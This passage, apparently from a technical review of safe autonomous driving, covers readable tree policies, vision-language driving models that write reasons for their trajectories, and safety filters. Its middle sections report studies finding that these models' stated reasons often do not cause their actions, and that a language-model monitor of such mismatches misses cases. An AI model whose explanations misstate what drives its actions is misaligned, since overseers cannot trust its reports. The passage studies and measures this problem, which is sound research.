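These returns are also a poor measure of safety. A collision ends an episode in the three traffic tasks, but a near miss does not reduce the return as long as the traffic flows at the right speed.

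In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), Paleja, Chen and colleagues added two simulations based on real motorways and counted dangerous events in one of them, a stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan. The policy had to join from a ramp and leave by a later exit, using 19 inputs such as the distances and speeds of nearby cars. The simulator prevents crashes, so they counted a deceleration of more than 10 m/s² as a collision. The best ICCT had four leaves and 49 parameters. In ten test episodes it had no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes, and its return was slightly higher than that of any network. A network with 862 parameters also had none of these events, while one with 71,426 had one collision, two instances of hard braking and three unsafe lane changes.

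The other four ICCTs tested on this road made between 7 and 30 unsafe lane changes. Ten episodes are too few to show that the best ICCT is safe. On the second motorway, part of Interstate 280 in California, two of the six ICCTs had clearly higher returns than all three networks.

### What people could do with them

Paleja and colleagues also asked 34 people to work out a policy's output by hand from given inputs. Each participant used a tree, a written description of a tree and a neural network, three times each. They were faster and more accurate with the tree than with the network, and rated it as more interpretable. They did about as well with the written description as with the tree. Neither practice nor a picture of the traffic situation improved the results.

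The study shows that people can follow a tree's calculation. An assessor would need to find a dangerous rule, such as the missing gap in the invented tree, and predict how a car will behave over a whole trip, and the study doesn't show that people can do either.

A computer can also check a tree quickly. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of inputs, bounded by the thresholds on the path to it. A linear formula reaches its highest and lowest values at corners of that box, so a program can find the range of possible outputs by going through the leaves one by one. Paleja and colleagues show that the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of tests times the number of inputs. For common kinds of neural network, every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

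Their example of a property to check is that the car never accelerates by more than 5 m/s² when a person is within 5 metres. In the invented tree, a similar check would prove that the car always brakes by at least 1 m/s² when the gap is under 5 metres. That property holds, but the car still hits the car ahead. The check misses the collision because, like the checks on the parking network, it covers the policy's output but not the car's motion.

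Fast checks would matter more if the tree changed after release. Paleja and colleagues sketch a procedure that adds tests to a tree when a deployed car meets new conditions. An engineer could quickly repeat this kind of check after each addition.

### Copying a network into a tree

Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, needs a trained network and works in rounds:

1. The network controls the system, and the software records each state and the network's action.
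2. A standard algorithm fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree takes control. The software records the states it reaches, together with the action the network would have chosen in each.
4. The software adds these records to the old ones and fits a new tree.

The procedure runs for a set number of rounds, 80 in one experiment, and returns the best tree. Letting the tree take control adds the states that its own errors lead to. When Paleja and colleagues copied their lane-keeping network using only states that the network itself had reached, even a tree with 256 leaves scored −359. When they included states reached by the tree, a tree with 16 leaves achieved the score of 395 shown in the table.

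VIPER also takes into account that some mistakes matter more than others. It gives each state a weight:

weight = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a)

V(s) is the return expected if the network controls the car from state s onward, and Q(s, a) is the return expected if the car first takes action a and the network then takes over. On an empty road, even the worst steering choice may be easy to correct, so the weight is small. Close behind a braking lorry, the worst choice causes a crash, so the weight is large. States with large weights appear more often in the data used to train the next tree.

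The weighting makes the trees much smaller. For a perfect score in the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves together), while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967.

### A copy that failed, and its repair

Bastani and colleagues then verified a tree with 31 nodes that played a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. This check covers the policy and the motion together, unlike the check on an ICCT's outputs. The ball moves in straight lines and the tree consists of thresholds, so linear inequalities can describe the whole game. The researchers used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to look for a starting state from which the ball would fail to return to the upper half of the screen within a fixed number of steps. If no such state exists, the paddle never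 misses, because the same argument applies after each return.

Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree moved the paddle back and forth and could miss the ball. The tree had played perfectly in 50 test games. The original network did not fail in this situation, so copying it into a tree had introduced the fault, though the network may have had other faults that nobody could check for. The researchers used this case to find the region where the tree chose a bad action, then added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each of these verification tasks took under 5 seconds.

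It best demonstrates the case for trees, because both the proof and the repair depended on the tree's simple structure. It also confirms that a copied tree, like other surrogates, does not reliably explain the network.

The tree is most likely to differ from the network in rare states. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 recorded driving states involve an emergency stop. A tree that differs from the network only in those ten still agrees with it 99.9% of the time, and adding tests where data is plentiful improves the fit more. VIPER's weights reduce this problem, but they can't help with a state that never appeared in the recordings.

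A rule based on the ratio of two inputs is also hard to reproduce in a tree that tests one input at a time. For example, a network might brake when the gap divided by the closing speed falls below 3 seconds. On a graph of gap against closing speed, that boundary is a slanted line, which the tree can only approximate with steps. Near the line, the tree and the network will disagree unless the steps are very fine.

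Bastani and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse a copy can perform than the network it imitates, but the proof requires a type of policy that is easier to fit than a decision tree. The limit therefore doesn't cover the trees VIPER produces, so engineers have to verify each tree directly.

Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021), in *Can you trust your autonomous car?*, applied this approach to driving. They first trained a network with safety distances built into the task, then extracted a decision tree using a procedure designed to preserve safe behaviour. They report that the tree was safer than the network. They also proved that the policy avoids all catastrophic events, but only for linearised dynamics, in which straight-line approximations that are accurate near a chosen operating point replace the equations of motion. A car that brakes hard or swerves can be far from that point,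 so the proof gives the least assurance for those manoeuvres.

### Meaningful inputs and large trees

All these trees depend on inputs with plain meanings. The driving simulators supplied exact positions and speeds, and VIPER's Pong tree received the position of the ball, although the network it copied worked from images. A reader could follow a test such as "is pixel 4,817 brighter than 0.3?" just as easily but would learn nothing from it. In a real car, a perception network would have to estimate the gap to the car ahead, and that network stays opaque. If it misses a stopped car, the tree will accelerate into the car even though its rules are readable.

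Bastani and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most verification methods already need a model of the motion in terms of positions and speeds. That argument is fair for a modular driving system, which calculates these quantities anyway. A readable tree also makes faults easier to locate, since an engineer can tell whether the car braked late because of a wrong value for the gap or a wrong rule. But a tree would not have helped the racing car in the hallway, whose laser readings were wrong.

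Even named inputs can be obscure. On the ring roads, the policy receives the position and speed of every car, with each car identified by a number. A reader can follow a test on the speed of car 14 without understanding why that speed should affect the acceleration.

Trees can also grow too large to read. Bastani and colleagues needed 9,757 nodes to copy a network that makes a simulated two-legged robot run, and the copy still scored 4% less. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) point out that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree. They distinguish calculating one action from reading the whole policy. A balanced tree with 16 leaves needs only four tests to choose an action, so a single decision can be easy to follow even in a big tree. This helps an investigator who wants to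 know why a car braked at a given moment, but an assessor who must judge the car's behaviour in general has to read all the branches.

Paleja and colleagues accept that difficult driving tasks may need trees too large for ordinary users to understand, but argue that experts could still verify them and interpret them one part at a time. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) instead shrinks copied trees by removing branches in stages, and tests each version on the same benchmark so that a reader can see which rules were removed and how that affected performance.

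### Whether readable policies still perform worse

How closely a simpler policy matches the original network's performance depends on the task. Kohler and colleagues copied trained networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. The copies almost always matched the originals on classic control problems, such as balancing a pole, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games, even with the best copying method. Trees tended to be the best simple policies on the Atari games, where the inputs described objects instead of pixels, and small networks tended to be best on the classic problems. No type of policy had the best balance of readability and performance on every task.

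Training a tree directly avoids the errors introduced by copying a network, but it remains hard. *SPOT* (2025), which proposes another way to do it, calls optimising a policy restricted to a decision tree "notoriously difficult".

Kohler and colleagues did not test any driving tasks, so the best evidence on driving comes from the ICCTs. These trees performed about as well as networks at lane keeping, traffic smoothing and motorway driving when the inputs were exact. None of those tasks included pedestrians, traffic lights or camera images, and trees may well perform noticeably worse in city driving or need to be much larger.

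## A driving model that states its reasons in words

Decision trees need inputs with plain meanings, such as a gap in metres. Some recent driving models instead take camera images as input and generate a written reason for each trajectory they plan. Unlike a surrogate or a saliency map, this reason comes from the driving model itself, but it does not make the policy interpretable.

The chip maker NVIDIA described one such model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). According to its product page *LLM Info*, NVIDIA announced its open Alpamayo models in January 2026 and released the weights of the largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, in August. NVIDIA advertises that developers can "inspect, validate and trust" how that model makes decisions. Most independent tests so far have been of the earlier Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5.

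### From camera images to a sentence and a trajectory

In the main experiments, Alpamayo-R1 receives two seconds of video from two front cameras, together with the car's recent motion. An encoder turns each image into tokens, the units that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. The language model then generates the reason one token at a time, basing each token on the images and the words so far.

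A smaller network, the action expert, produces the trajectory. It can use the language model's internal results for the images, the motion and the written reason. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five to ten steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second. Simple equations of motion convert these pairs into a 6.4-second trajectory.

The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, including 70 milliseconds to write a 40-token reason.

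NVIDIA prepared 700,000 labelled video segments to teach the model to write reasons. Human annotators and large language models looked for possible causes in the two seconds before a decision, then chose the decision from a fixed list that includes yielding and changing lanes. This order keeps the reasons from mentioning events that had not happened yet. The labels are an observer's later explanations of what a recorded driver did. A model trained on them learns to write similar explanations, which may not match its own computation.

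### Rewarding the reason, the trajectory and their agreement

After this training by imitation, NVIDIA applied reinforcement learning. The model generates several outputs for the same scene, and the software scores each one and compares it with the group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. The reward has three parts:

- a grade from 0 to 5, in which another large model compares the written reason with a reference
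- a score of 1 if simple rules find that the trajectory matches the manoeuvre in the text, and 0 otherwise
- penalties for distance from the human driver's trajectory, for collisions and for jerk

NVIDIA tested the parts separately on a small version with half a billion parameters:

| Training | Average trajectory error | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
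| + reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + rewards for reasoning and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, rewarding only the reasoning raised its grade by 45%, but the trajectories matched the text less often than before and were slightly less accurate. A model can therefore learn to write better reasons without driving according to them.

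In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), an annotator compared the reasons that Alpamayo models gave in 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even where the reasons had stayed the same or become worse.

NVIDIA also tested whether writing reasons improves the driving. On difficult recorded scenes, the model's best of six predicted trajectories averaged 0.868 metres from the human driver's when it wrote reasons, compared with 0.994 metres for a version that produced only trajectories. A version that named the manoeuvre without giving a reason averaged 0.928 metres, so about half of the gain came from naming the manoeuvre.

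In 75 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each, the model left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% without reasoning. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, but the uncertainty was two to three percentage points, so that difference means little. When NVIDIA counted only the close encounters that were the car's fault, the average distance between incidents was almost the same, at 0.87 and 0.86 kilometres. The other road users replayed recorded movements and could not react to the car. NVIDIA also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention, but this demonstration did not measure safety.

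Good results in this simulator do not require a large reasoning model. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters that scored higher there than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which have about 10 billion.

### The car slows and the text names a pedestrian

Suppose a car slows down before a crossing and the model writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian. The reason is plausible, because the images show a pedestrian there, and it agrees with the car's action. But the car ahead is also braking, and the network may have learned to slow for brake lights whether or not anyone is crossing.

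The text would look the same in that case, because the model has learned from many labelled scenes that people mention pedestrians at crossings. It generates both the text and the trajectory from the same images. An engineer who trusts the explanation will expect the car to slow for the next pedestrian even with no car ahead, but it may not.

Removing the pedestrian from the images tests whether the pedestrian affects the trajectory, and changing the text while leaving the images alone tests whether the text does. The car may be slowing for the pedestrian even if the text has no influence on it. The text is then a correct description, but correcting a wrong description would not correct the driving.

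The structure of the model leaves this open. Its output follows the formula:

p(text, trajectory | scene) = p(text | scene) × p(trajectory | text, scene)

The last term is conditioned on both the scene and the text. If training leads the action expert to ignore the text, the term reduces to p(trajectory | scene), and the model still writes fluent reasons. Foutter and colleagues therefore call agreement between text and action necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that in some other designs the trajectory does not depend on the text at all, because the model produces the two side by side from shared visual features.

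### Changing the text and watching the trajectory

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the text generated by four driving models and had each model plan again from the same images. They deleted the text, rewrote the decision to contradict the original, or pasted in a decision from another scene. Because any change of wording can shift the output slightly, they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. For scale, they also measured how much the output shifted when they blanked the cameras.

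The table shows the average shift of the trajectory in metres. The ORION results come from a different set of scenes.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision contradicted | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.475 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.261 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | −0.018 | 0.022 | 2.41 |

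The content of the text has some influence on the trajectory that Alpamayo 1.5 plans. Contradicting the decision stated in the text moved the trajectory 19% as much as blanking the cameras did, and shifted its endpoint by 2.1 metres. Deleting the text made no more difference than rewording it, so the model hardly needs the text to plan.

Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and whether 2.1 metres is a large change depends on how the text was edited. Changing "move left" to "move right" within a lane would be expected to produce a shift of about that size. But a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds at constant speed, and stops after about 17 metres if it brakes at 3 m/s². If the text controlled the car, changing "stop" to "continue" would therefore move the endpoint by almost 50 metres.

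According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 was trained without reinforcement learning, while Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with it. Alpamayo 1.5 reacts more consistently to contradictory text, which suggests that the extra training strengthened the link between the model's stated reasons and its driving.

AutoVLA shows that a model's stated decision can agree with its trajectory while having little effect on it. In one set of scenes, the trajectory ended on the side named in the text in 187 of 202 cases, but pasting in a decision from another scene moved the trajectory only about a centimetre more than a paraphrase did.

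Alpamayo 1.5 ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. This probably understates the agreement, because a car that moves slightly left in a lane bending right can still end up on the right. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) took the shape of the road into account and judged that Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory matched its text in 74 of 100 cases.

Manalu and colleagues also erased objects that the models had given as reasons. The new texts no longer mentioned those objects, so they do respond to the images, but the planned trajectories did not always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it was moving right to avoid a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it was moving left, but planned almost the same trajectory.

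### Conflicting results

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found no influence of the text on Alpamayo 1.5. They took a scene in which the car accelerates through a green light and inserted five contradictory reasons, including a red light that required emergency braking. The trajectory stayed the same, even when they hid the images and the car's recent motion from the model. This test used a single scene, so the results of Manalu and colleagues, from 349 driving events, deserve more weight.

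Other studies found a stronger link between the written reasons and the driving. Yu and colleagues report that *VLADriveBench*, which also changed the text, found that the text influences the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of ORION. They also cite an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor data and found that trajectories deviated 5.3 times as much when the written reason also changed. This is weaker evidence that the text affects the trajectory, because a disturbance big enough to change the text may also change the trajectory directly.

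Together, the experiments suggest that the text affects Alpamayo 1.5, but far less than the images do. How well a model writes about causes is also a poor guide to how well it drives. Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues found practically no correlation between accuracy on 7,285 questions about causes in traffic scenes and accuracy of the planned trajectories.

Foutter and colleagues tried to strengthen the link between the model's stated reasons and its driving through training. They built a second model that checks whether the scene description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the manoeuvre and trajectory follow from the justification. Using the results of these checks as a reward raised the share of fully consistent outputs from 43% to 61%, compared with rewarding only accurate trajectories. The average trajectory error rose from 4.17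 to 4.32 metres.

They then inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model responded appropriately in both text and trajectory in only 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6% (about three). These counts are too small to show that the training helped.

### Heat maps

A saliency map of a camera image, often drawn as a heat map, might highlight the pedestrian in the crossing example. The highlighted location doesn't explain why the network responded, since it could be responding to the person or to the stripes on the road behind.

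Some heat maps show attention weights, which determine how much information the network takes from each part of the image. A large weight does not establish that the information changed the trajectory. Maps made by blurring parts of the image come closer to showing causes, because they test whether changing the input changes the output. But if a pedestrian and brake lights ahead would each be enough to make the car slow down, blurring only one changes nothing, and the map shows neither. Erasing one object at a time has the same weakness.

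Adebayo and colleagues tested several heat-map methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps revealed little about what the networks had learned. Other methods passed the test, but this does not prove that their maps show what caused a network's output.

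### Using imperfect reasons to find faults

Written reasons can be useful even if they don't cause the action. When the stated reasons and the trajectory disagree, at least one is probably wrong, and an engineer can search for such cases without knowing how the network produced either.

Yu and colleagues tested this idea on 150 pairs of texts and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation. They first judged whether each text fitted the images, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. A third of the texts failed, mostly because they mentioned something the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Only 16 of 42 texts about lane changes passed.

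Of the 100 texts that passed, 26 did not match their trajectories. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%). A mismatch was therefore a useful warning sign, although these figures rest on only nine unsafe trajectories.

The researchers also automated the comparison, using a language model as the judge. They scored it with F1, which reaches 1 only if the judge finds every mismatch and raises no false alarms. Four judges scored between 0.56 and 0.62 when given only the coordinates of the trajectory, and between 0.65 and 0.82 when also given its position relative to the lane. Such a monitor could run in the car and trigger a conventional fallback controller, but false alarms were common. People had also removed the unreliable texts beforehand, which nobody could do while the car is driving.

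The method also misses cases in which the text and the trajectory are both wrong but agree with each other. In a separate set of hazardous scenes, five of the 15 unsafe trajectories matched their text. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, it may write that the road is clear and drive on, and the monitor will find no mismatch.

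## Correcting unsafe actions with computed reachable sets

A constraint layer, also called a safety filter or shield, is software between the policy and the vehicle that blocks or corrects any action it cannot show to be safe. It checks only the action, unlike a monitor that compares a driving model's text with its trajectory. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes such filters as independent of the policy. The network can therefore be any size and can even change after release, as in the experiments with online learning behind a filter.

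Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort constraint layers into three kinds:

- Masking: the policy can choose only from actions that the layer has already found to be safe.
- Replacement: the policy chooses freely, and the layer swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, such as full braking or a random pick from the safe actions.
- Projection: the layer swaps an unsafe action for the safe action closest to it.

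Suppose the car must brake at 2 m/s² or more, but the policy selects an acceleration of 1 m/s². Masking would have prevented the policy from selecting that action. Replacement might make the car brake at 8 m/s², while projection would make it brake at 2 m/s².

Masking is easiest when the policy picks from a short list of manoeuvres, as with shields built from discrete traffic models, because the software can check each one. It is harder with continuous steering and acceleration, because the safe actions can form separate, irregularly shaped sets. For example, a car may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or right but not drive straight on.

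To give a lasting guarantee, every kind of layer must treat an action as safe only if it leads to a state in which at least one safe action is available. A car that starts in such a state then never runs out of safe actions. The stop-sign rule met this requirement because the car could still brake in time after every permitted decision.

### From every possible input to the nearest safe one

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, built a layer that uses projection. While the car is driving, the layer repeats three steps:

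1. It computes the reachable set for all the inputs the car could apply from its current state.
2. It finds where this set meets an obstacle and removes the inputs that could lead there.
3. If it has removed the policy's input, it applies the closest remaining one.

The second step works only if the layer can compute which part of the reachable set each input leads to, so Kochdumper and colleagues describe the set with formulas that keep the inputs as variables.

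An invented example with acceleration alone shows the principle. A car travels at 20 m/s and holds a constant acceleration a for 0.8 seconds. It covers 16 + 0.32a metres, and disturbances can add up to 0.1 metres. If the rear of a stationary lorry is 15.5 metres ahead, the car avoids it during those 0.8 seconds only if:

16 + 0.32a + 0.1 ≤ 15.5

This means that a must be −1.875 m/s² or lower. If the policy wants to hold its speed, the layer applies −1.875 m/s² instead.

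With steering included, the formulas become polynomials and the reachable set has curved edges. The layer must also account for the car's length and width. Because the car may be able to pass on either side of an obstacle, the search for the closest safe input involves both continuous values and yes-or-no choices, which makes it slow. For driving, Kochdumper and colleagues therefore enclosed the curved sets in slightly larger sets with straight edges. This never lets an unsafe input through, but it excludes some safe ones.

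The lorry example also shows that the basic method guarantees safety only up to the end of the period it examines. After 0.8 seconds the car is right behind the lorry and still travelling at 18.5 m/s, so it will crash. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest either having a fail-safe planner take over when the layer finds no safe input, or having the layer accept only plans that end with the vehicle safely at a standstill.

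### Every lawful movement of the other cars

A lorry may also be moving, and nobody knows what its driver will do next. Kochdumper and colleagues used SPOT, a prediction tool unrelated to the decision-tree method of the same name. It computes all the space that other road users could occupy while obeying the traffic rules, without guessing which movement is most likely. The layer treats that space as an obstacle.

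If a car in the next lane is doing 25 m/s and can brake or accelerate by up to 8 m/s², it will be between 17.4 and 22.6 metres further on after 0.8 seconds. After 3 seconds it could be between 39 and 111 metres further on, and it could also have changed lanes. Predicting further ahead lets the layer react to dangers earlier, but leaves it less free road because other cars could be in more places.

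The guarantee covers unlikely but lawful movements, such as hard braking for no visible reason, but not unlawful ones, such as running a red light. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for this legal safety, in which a collision that others make unavoidable does not count as the automated car's failure. Passengers may expect a stronger guarantee from a car described as provably safe.

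### Results in 2,000 traffic scenarios

Kochdumper and colleagues tested the layer on CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic scenarios, using a car modelled on a BMW 320i. The layer looked 0.8 seconds ahead and computed a new plan every 0.4 seconds. They had trained the policy without the layer.

| Controller | Collisions | Goal reached | Average optimisation time |
|---|---|---|---|
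| Policy alone | 10 (0.5%) | 1,907 (95.35%) | – |
| Policy with layer | 0 | 1,925 (96.25%) | 43 ms |
| Policy with layer, similar constraints merged | 0 | 1,924 (96.20%) | 35 ms |

In one scenario, the policy alone changed lanes too early and hit a lorry. With the layer, the car changed lanes slightly later and reached its goal. Avoided collisions can explain at most ten of the 18 additional successes, so the corrections appear to have also helped in scenarios where the policy alone failed without colliding.

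The result is good, but the layer prevented a crash in only ten scenarios, because the policy drove the other 1,990 without crashing. The layer also received the exact states of the surrounding vehicles, which a real car would have to estimate.

The optimisation took about a tenth of the time between plans. The layer is much faster than the offline proofs for the racing car because it does not analyse the network. Kochdumper and colleagues also computed 60 reachable sets in advance, so the layer only had to pick out the relevant part of one while driving. Sixty were enough because a car moves the same way whatever its position or heading. For systems without such symmetries, the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

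The average calculation takes 43 milliseconds, but some may take too long. Kochdumper and colleagues describe a standard solution, in which the designer sets a time limit and the layer starts its calculation from all the states the car could be in when that time is up. If the calculation overruns, the car continues with its previous safe plan or carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

They also tested the layer on a one-tenth-scale racing car like those used in the hallway experiments, at no more than 0.5 m/s. They first recorded the real car's movements and chose error bounds wide enough to cover every difference between the recordings and the model. Without the layer, the policy drove the car into an obstacle, but with it the car went around the obstacle and reached its goal. This method deals directly with the simulation-to-reality gap, but the bounds depend on the recordings, and a worn tyre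 or a slippery floor could produce errors that the recordings did not contain.

### A safe following distance

A car at motorway speed needs several seconds to stop, so a layer that looks 0.8 seconds ahead can react too late. For following another car, a formula can cover the entire stop:

required gap = vt + v² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the car's own speed, t its reaction time, b its braking deceleration, u the leader's speed and B the leader's braking deceleration. The first two terms give the distance the car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the leader covers while braking to a stop.

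Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s behind a leader travelling at 25 m/s. The leader brakes immediately at 8 m/s², while the car continues at constant speed for 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². To stop just behind the leader, the car needs an initial gap of 15 + 75 − 39 = 51 metres.

Suppose worn tyres reduce the car's braking from 6 to 5 m/s². The required gap rises to 66 metres. A car that keeps only 51 metres will hit the stationary leader at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h, even though the layer has applied its formula correctly. The guarantee depends on the assumed braking value, and a cautious value makes the car leave larger gaps on every journey.

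The assumption about the leader matters just as much. If the leader runs into a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the last term disappears and the required gap is 90 metres. A layer that assumes the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s² does not protect against this.

### Control barrier functions

The main alternative to computing reachable sets on the road is a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is non-negative in safe states. For the following example, a suitable choice is:

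h = actual gap − required gap

The layer then looks for the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the positive number α. The condition lets h fall quickly when h is large, more slowly as h approaches zero, and not at all when h is zero. If the condition always holds, h never becomes negative.

In the example, the layer has to assume that the leader may start braking at 8 m/s² at any moment. The gap is already shrinking by 5 metres per second, and such braking would also shorten the leader's remaining stopping distance by 25 metres per second. The car's own acceleration a changes the required gap at a rate of 5.5a. Together, these give:

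rate of change of h = −30 − 5.5a

Suppose α is 1 and the gap is 71 metres, so h is 20. The condition becomes −30 − 5.5a ≥ −20, so the car must brake by at least 1.8 m/s². If the policy brakes at 3 m/s², the layer does not change the action. If the policy outputs zero acceleration, the layer makes the car brake at 1.8 m/s². At a gap of 51 metres, h is zero and the car must brake by at least 5.5 m/s². That is within the car's limit of 6 m/s², so the layer can still find a permitted action.

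The method has the advantage of needing no fixed horizon. If the inputs enter the equations of motion linearly, the optimisation is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* notes that such filters need little computation to run once the function is known.

Finding the function is much harder. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as the main challenge, because the function has to work within a real vehicle's braking and steering limits. Kochdumper and colleagues add that moving obstacles make the search harder, that the functions often exclude many safe states, and that measurement errors are difficult to include. They were promoting a competing method, but their objections match what later researchers found.

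Engineers can derive a suitable function from a backward reachability calculation like the one for the taxiing aircraft. But the calculation uses a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues consider it impractical for more than four. Even the simple bicycle model of a car has four or five.

Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, point out that filtering also takes a lot of computation when many vehicles constrain each other, as at a busy junction. They therefore use the barrier condition only during training, when the policy loses reward in proportion to how badly its action violates the condition. Safety is not guaranteed, because no safety layer corrects the policy's actions in operation. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, tested an improved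 reward of this kind. Their vehicles collided 0.05 times per kilometre on the map used for training, compared with 0.86 for an ordinary time-to-collision reward. On a map the policies had not seen, the rate was 0.59, which is far too high to do without a safety layer.

### The cost in performance

A constraint layer can make a vehicle slower or stop it from completing its task. Krasowski and colleagues measured this loss of performance with an inverted pendulum and a simulated drone that had to hover. They compared masking, replacement and projection across five training algorithms, with ten runs of each.

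All the layers prevented every safety violation, while policies without a layer still committed some at the end of training. In the drone task, replacement achieved a higher average reward than projection or masking and intervened less often. When the researchers deducted reward for each intervention, policies with replacement or projection outperformed the average policy without a layer, so enforcing safety did not lastingly reduce performance in this task.

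The success of replacement is surprising because Kochdumper and colleagues had argued for projection. They reasoned that a replacement action may differ so much from the policy's choice that the vehicle cannot complete its task. But Krasowski and colleagues found that projection also has a disadvantage. The safe action closest to the policy's choice usually lies at the edge of what is permitted and often takes the vehicle to a state with fewer safe actions, so a few unsafe choices in a row can leave it with almost none.

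Hovering differs too much from driving for the drone results to settle which of the three kinds of layer a car should use. A drone that receives a random safe action can recover in empty air, but a car that brakes fully whenever its policy makes a mistake endangers the traffic behind it. The results do justify comparing the three kinds in traffic.

The drawbacks of correction also depend on how often the policy is wrong. In another experiment by Kochdumper and colleagues, a drone flew through tunnels full of obstacles, and the layer corrected 5,078 of 5,760 actions (88%), so it largely determined how the drone moved.

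The layer can also be too cautious. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stays at the side of the road forever because the layer cannot prove any other action safe.

Putting the safety rule into the reward avoids the safety layer but doesn't guarantee that the policy will follow the rule. Kochdumper and colleagues trained a third drone to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden area. With only a penalty for entering the area, the policy needed 2 million training steps instead of 400,000 and still broke the rule afterwards. A policy trained with the layer never broke the rule, even during training.

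### When no permitted action is left

Projection requires at least one safe action to project onto. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, small numerical errors were enough to leave the optimisation without a solution. On a road, another driver's behaviour can also make the optimisation unsolvable.

Suppose a car doing 25 m/s cuts in 20 metres ahead of the car in the car-following example. The required gap is still 51 metres, so h drops to −31. To satisfy the barrier condition, the following car would have to brake at about 11 m/s², but it can brake at only 6, so the layer has no permitted action and its guarantee no longer applies. A crash is still avoidable unless the other driver brakes hard in the next few seconds, so the following car needs a rule for what to do in the meantime.

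*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that show in advance where safety conditions will conflict with the limits of brakes or motors. The tests apply to systems with linear equations of motion. A steering car's equations are nonlinear, so engineers could use the tests only with a linear approximation.

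If the function h is badly chosen, the car can be left with no permitted action even when nobody cuts in. Xu and colleagues explain this problem for layers that check only the next step. These layers often use the distance to the other vehicle as h and limit how much it may shrink in one step. That limit does not depend on speed, but stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

In one tested setting, the distance may shrink by at most a tenth in each 0.1-second step. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres per step, so the condition does not require braking until the distance is about 14 metres. The car needs 16 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², so no permitted action can prevent the crash by the time the layer intervenes.

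In Xu and colleagues' solution, the layer looks ahead until every vehicle has stopped. For each possible action, it predicts what would happen if the car took that action for one step and all vehicles then braked fully along their routes. It permits the action only if the vehicles would stay clear of each other and of the lane boundaries. Full braking is then always available at the next step, because the layer has just checked it.

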